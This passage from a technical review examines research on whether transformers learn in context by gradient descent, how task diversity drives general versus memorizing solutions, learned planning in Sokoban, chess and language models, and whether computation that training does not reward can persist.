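Ordinary gradient descent would start with the weights (0, 0). Each example contributes its label times its input to the update, and the three contributions add up to (3, 0). With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are (1.5, 0), which predict 1.5 for the query.

Attention can get the same number without calculating any weights for the rule. It compares the query with each example by taking a dot product (multiplying matching entries and adding the results), multiplies each dot product by the example's label, and adds everything up. The last column sums to 3, and half of that is 1.5. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives the general formula, where η is the step size:

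$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_t y_t\, (x_t \cdot x_{\text{query}}).$$

A second layer can repeat the calculation with the remaining errors in place of the labels. The errors here are 0.5, −1 and −0.5, and the second step moves the prediction from 1.5 to −0.75, much closer to −1.

Building weights by hand that carry out gradient descent shows only that such weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single attention layer without softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into shares of a total. They trained it on freshly generated problems, mostly with ten inputs and ten examples each. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights closely matched the hand-built ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets worked just as well. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer's error increased by the same amount as that of gradient descent.

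Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. A variant of gradient descent that also adjusts the inputs between steps described these networks well. When inputs and labels arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network used its first layer to join each label to its input and its second to perform one step of gradient descent.

Nobody programmed gradient descent into these networks, but every training problem consisted of examples followed by a query, so the loss directly rewarded a procedure for learning from examples. Attention isn't essential, since *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* reports that certain recurrent networks learn the same algorithm from the same kind of problem.

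### Whether language models do the same

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some setting of a transformer's weights performs gradient descent on its prompt from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such a setting. They argue that researchers have offered evidence for the first claim as though it supported the second. The same mistake is the main weakness of the argument from universality.

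Shen and colleagues have several objections to the second claim:

- The regression networks trained only on sequences of examples, while language models train on ordinary text.
- In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built solution would make over 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices zero. The real matrices are much less sparse.
- Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's predictions change when the same examples appear in a different order.
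- GPT-J's ability to learn in context stayed about the same over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing, so it can't depend on one exact setting.

Researchers compared LLaMA's in-context predictions with those of copies trained on the same examples by gradient descent, and found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's output differently.

The objection about order rules out an exact match with gradient descent on a whole batch, but not an approximate version that processes examples from left to right. The objection about zeros applies to one construction, and many other weights could have the same effect. Still, Shen and colleagues are right to call the equivalence an open hypothesis, because success on regression problems is weak evidence of how a language model learns to translate from three examples.

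Even for linear regression, transformers may learn an algorithm other than gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers converge at the faster rate typical of methods that use the curvature of the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why the algorithm might depend on the training data. If the training inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, a method that rescales those directions can learn much faster from a typical prompt. So the training data influence which learning algorithm a network acquires, as well as whether it acquires one.

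### How many tasks a general method needs

A network trained on a limited set of tasks can memorize them and use the prompt to recognize which one it faces, so it doesn't need a general learning method. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured when transformers stop relying on memorized tasks.

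Each task was a hidden rule with eight weights, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. All training prompts came from a fixed pool of tasks. The best strategy for that pool is to compare the examples with every task in it and average the tasks' predictions, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples better. This strategy fails on tasks outside the pool. The general alternative is ridge regression, which fits a rule directly to the examples while keeping its weights small.

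With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer matched the memorizing strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it became more like ridge regression. Further training on the same pool made the network more like the memorizer when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression when it was above.

This is probably the best example of generality that the loss did not require. The loss covered only tasks in the pool, and memorizing them would have lowered it further, yet the network learned to solve tasks it had never seen. The loss still explains most of the result, because ridge regression also does very well on the tasks in the pool. But it doesn't explain why training produced ridge regression instead of a memorizing solution with slightly lower loss.

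A preference for simpler solutions could explain why the network adopts a general method once its training tasks are varied enough. Memorizing 32,768 tasks means storing about 262,000 numbers, while ridge regression needs none of them. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold of task variety for this switch, although performance also suffered. Making their smaller model deeper or wider, and so more expressive, raised the threshold, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument from universality.

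Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found similar behavior in a system that can't learn new internal features at all. Their kernel machines predict the answer to a prompt by combining the answers to training prompts according to a fixed measure of similarity. As the number of training prompts grows, such a machine learns the answer in stages:

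1. It learns the average of the training tasks.
2. It learns terms that multiply three numbers from the prompt, and its error on new tasks drops close to that of the general method.
3. It learns more complicated terms that pull its predictions toward the nearest memorized task, and its error on new tasks rises again.

Like the terms in the second stage, the formula for one step of gradient descent multiplies a label, an input and the query. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the general solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorizing one. In-context learning of this kind can't be evidence that a universal substrate is acquiring many algorithms, because a machine with fixed features can do it too.

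They also experimented with transformers and substantially delayed memorization by changing the statistics of the training tasks while keeping their number fixed. They argue that a pool of training tasks supports generalization when it closely resembles a bell-shaped distribution, and that the number of tasks matters less in itself.

Raventós and colleagues had considered whether their networks were undertrained. They trained a smaller model four times as long, and above its threshold it showed no sign of returning to memorization. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggest how both findings could be right. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by a fixed set of ten-symbol Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one.

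Researchers cut one internal connection at a time to find out which ones mattered. When trained on few chains, the network used the whole sequence to identify the chain and then recalled its stored probabilities. When trained on many, it developed an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checks what followed them, a method that works on any chain. With an intermediate number, the induction head formed first and the memorizing circuit later replaced it.

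The delay before this replacement grew rapidly as the number of chains approached a second, higher threshold. Gibson and colleagues think that above this threshold the general circuit stays indefinitely, because the network can't reliably store and retrieve so many chains. Below it, the network uses the general method only until it memorizes the chains, as Turnbull and Simon describe. On this account, a general method lasts partly because the network lacks the capacity to memorize instead.

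### In-context learning that disappears

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed this kind of replacement in an image-labeling task. Their main network had 12 layers and learned 1,600 kinds of handwritten character. Each prompt contained eight labeled images and a ninth to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and the prompt always included labeled examples of the character in the ninth image, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it.

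To test whether the network relied on memory or the prompt, Singh and colleagues relabeled the characters at random as 0 or 1. Memory no longer helped, so the network could beat 50% accuracy only by using the prompt. Accuracy on this test rose early in training, then declined over tens of millions of steps while the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had missed the decline because they stopped training too soon.

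Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Using more kinds of character slowed the decline, and penalizing large weights seemed to prevent it. This is roughly the reverse of grokking, with a narrow solution replacing a general one.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the two strategies help each other develop even as they compete. In its experiments, in-context learning lasted when the image to be labeled exactly matched one in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the decline as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complex it is.

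Whichever account is right, training preserves a general procedure only if it keeps reducing the loss. In language models it probably does, because new text constantly introduces names and formats that the model can't have memorized.

### Training on the output of random programs

If varied data produce general procedures, the most varied data would come from running every kind of program. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained ordinary networks on the output of random programs for a universal machine, written in a seven-instruction variant of the programming language Brainfuck. Each program was limited to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. The networks had to predict each symbol from the ones before it, without seeing the program.

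A network that did this perfectly would match a version of Solomonoff's learner with limited time and memory. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the data lead to this predictor in the limit, provided that the network can represent it and training can find it, two conditions that have been problems throughout this report.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested transformers, LSTMs and three other recurrent designs in three sizes. Larger networks predicted better, and all the designs beat a rough estimate of the worst-case performance of Solomonoff's learner. Transformers trained on the output of hidden programs also became slightly more accurate at separate tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But accuracy fell as the hidden programs got longer, and the transformers generally did poorly on sequences longer than those in training. The researchers say they can't guarantee that the networks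 imitate the universality of Solomonoff's learner.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) used random neural networks to generate training data. He fed random characters into an LSTM with random weights, and often fed the output into another random LSTM. He then trained transformers on about 20 million of the resulting strings and tested them, without further training, on English Wikipedia, a German book and computer code.

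The transformers had not been trained on any language, yet they predicted this text much better than chance. They also beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from up to five previous ones, using counts from the same context. The larger transformers did better. Further training on Wikipedia or code was also faster than training from random weights.

The patterns that carried over were probably quite basic. For example, in almost any kind of text, a character that is common at the start is likely to be common later. Bloem's transformers failed to solve a task in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse, and they did worse than the simple statistical model on most of his artificial tests. He says that a truly universal model should have no trouble with such tasks and calls his use of "universal" a slight overstatement.

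These experiments help separate the effect of the substrate from that of the data. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and found that the same transformer design learned either to memorize or to use a general method. Five different designs all learned broad prediction skills from the universal machine's output. So the data largely determine how general the learned procedure is. The substrate still sets limits, since LSTMs handled longer sequences better than transformers in some tests.

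Even a universal data source doesn't supply all programs equally often. Grau-Moya and colleagues mention that a random program could print the works of Shakespeare, but is extremely unlikely to. By changing how they sampled programs, they produced 137 times as many interesting ones. Bloem found that random LSTMs were a better source than the universal machine, perhaps because LSTMs run faster on graphics chips, allowing more computation in the same time. Training on universal data can make a wide range of short programs useful to a network, but it creates almost no pressure to learn long ones.

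### Planning that nobody programmed

Some of the clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on Sokoban by rewarding good play, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. The network solved more levels when they let it run for extra internal steps before its first move.

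Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of this type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes succeeded, and the plans they revealed improved over the network's internal steps. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different route, the player usually followed it. The plans appeared during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra steps.

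Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues studied a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Its internal plan predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute before a move that mattered. In later work, they partly recovered its planning method from the weights. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can replace it.

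This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant, and it appeared under the conditions they described. The levels varied, mistakes were costly, and the network had a memory and repeated steps. Planning also increased the reward, so training selected for it.

Erik Jenner and colleagues found a more limited kind of look-ahead in the chess program Leela (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). Leela normally combines a network with a separate search program, but they examined the network alone, as it chose a move in a single pass. In puzzles with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They also replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly different position. Replacing the activations for the square that a piece would reach in that later move had an unusually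 large effect on the network's choice of first move.

The network had learned to imitate moves chosen with the help of the search program, so training directly rewarded it for anticipating the result of a search. The experiments show that it considers future moves along a likely line, but do not show that it compares many alternatives as a search program does.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) shows that a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, can also plan. The researchers gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".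 Such substitutions worked in about 70% of the poems they tested, but they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Human poets choose words that lead up to a rhyme, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict the words before it more accurately. The loss therefore rewards planning, even though it scores only one token at a time and nobody trained the model specifically to plan rhymes.

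### Computation that helps with nothing

All these procedures improved the network's predictions or its rewards. The argument's more surprising conclusion is about computation that improves neither, like the primality test that never affects the output.

Gradient descent has no way to build such a test. If a group of weights has no effect on the output for any training input, the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them. If the test does affect the output but is unrelated to the task, it will usually raise the loss, and training will weaken it. A useless algorithm must therefore have another origin.

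A computation could be present in the initial random weights, but this is realistic only for very simple functions and irregular activity, because random weights almost never compute a complicated function chosen in advance.

Computation that training doesn't directly reward could be a by-product of a useful procedure. For example, a network that learns ridge regression can handle tasks outside its training pool. But by-products like this only extend the procedure that training favored.

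The procedure could also have been useful earlier in training. The induction head is a good candidate, because it is an organized algorithm that helped until memorization worked better and replaced it. But in the networks Gibson and colleagues studied, the attention pattern typical of an induction head was weak once the memorizing circuit had taken over. The ability Singh and colleagues measured also faded instead of remaining available.

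Weight decay helps explain why leftover computations fade. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by 0.003%. If nothing counteracts this, about 5% of the weight remains after 100,000 steps. A signal that passes through four layers of such weights shrinks to about six millionths of its original strength. The computation might still be correct, but ordinary changes elsewhere in the network would easily drown it out.

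Without weight decay, unused weights could keep their values indefinitely unless training repurposed them. But networks often use the same neurons for several purposes, so training that improves a useful computation may damage a useless one that shares its neurons. A useless computation would be most likely to survive in a large network with spare capacity, or if useful parts of the network had come to depend on it. In the second case, removing it would raise the loss, so it would no longer be entirely useless.

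Researchers have found leftovers, such as the sixth frequency in the modular addition network and the extra circles in the Pizza network. These are fragments of methods for the same task. None of the studies described here found an organized algorithm unrelated to anything training rewarded, but most of their methods would have missed one that had no effect on the output.

It is also hard to tell which computations are useless to a large language model. Text on the internet includes lists of primes, chess games, program traces and solved puzzles, so even a primality test could slightly improve a model's predictions. If researchers found one, they would have to rule out that it helped predict the training text before calling it useless.

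For a more direct experiment, researchers could compile a working primality test into the spare weights of a small network. They could then train the network on an unrelated task, with and without weight decay, and check at intervals whether the test's internal steps still worked.
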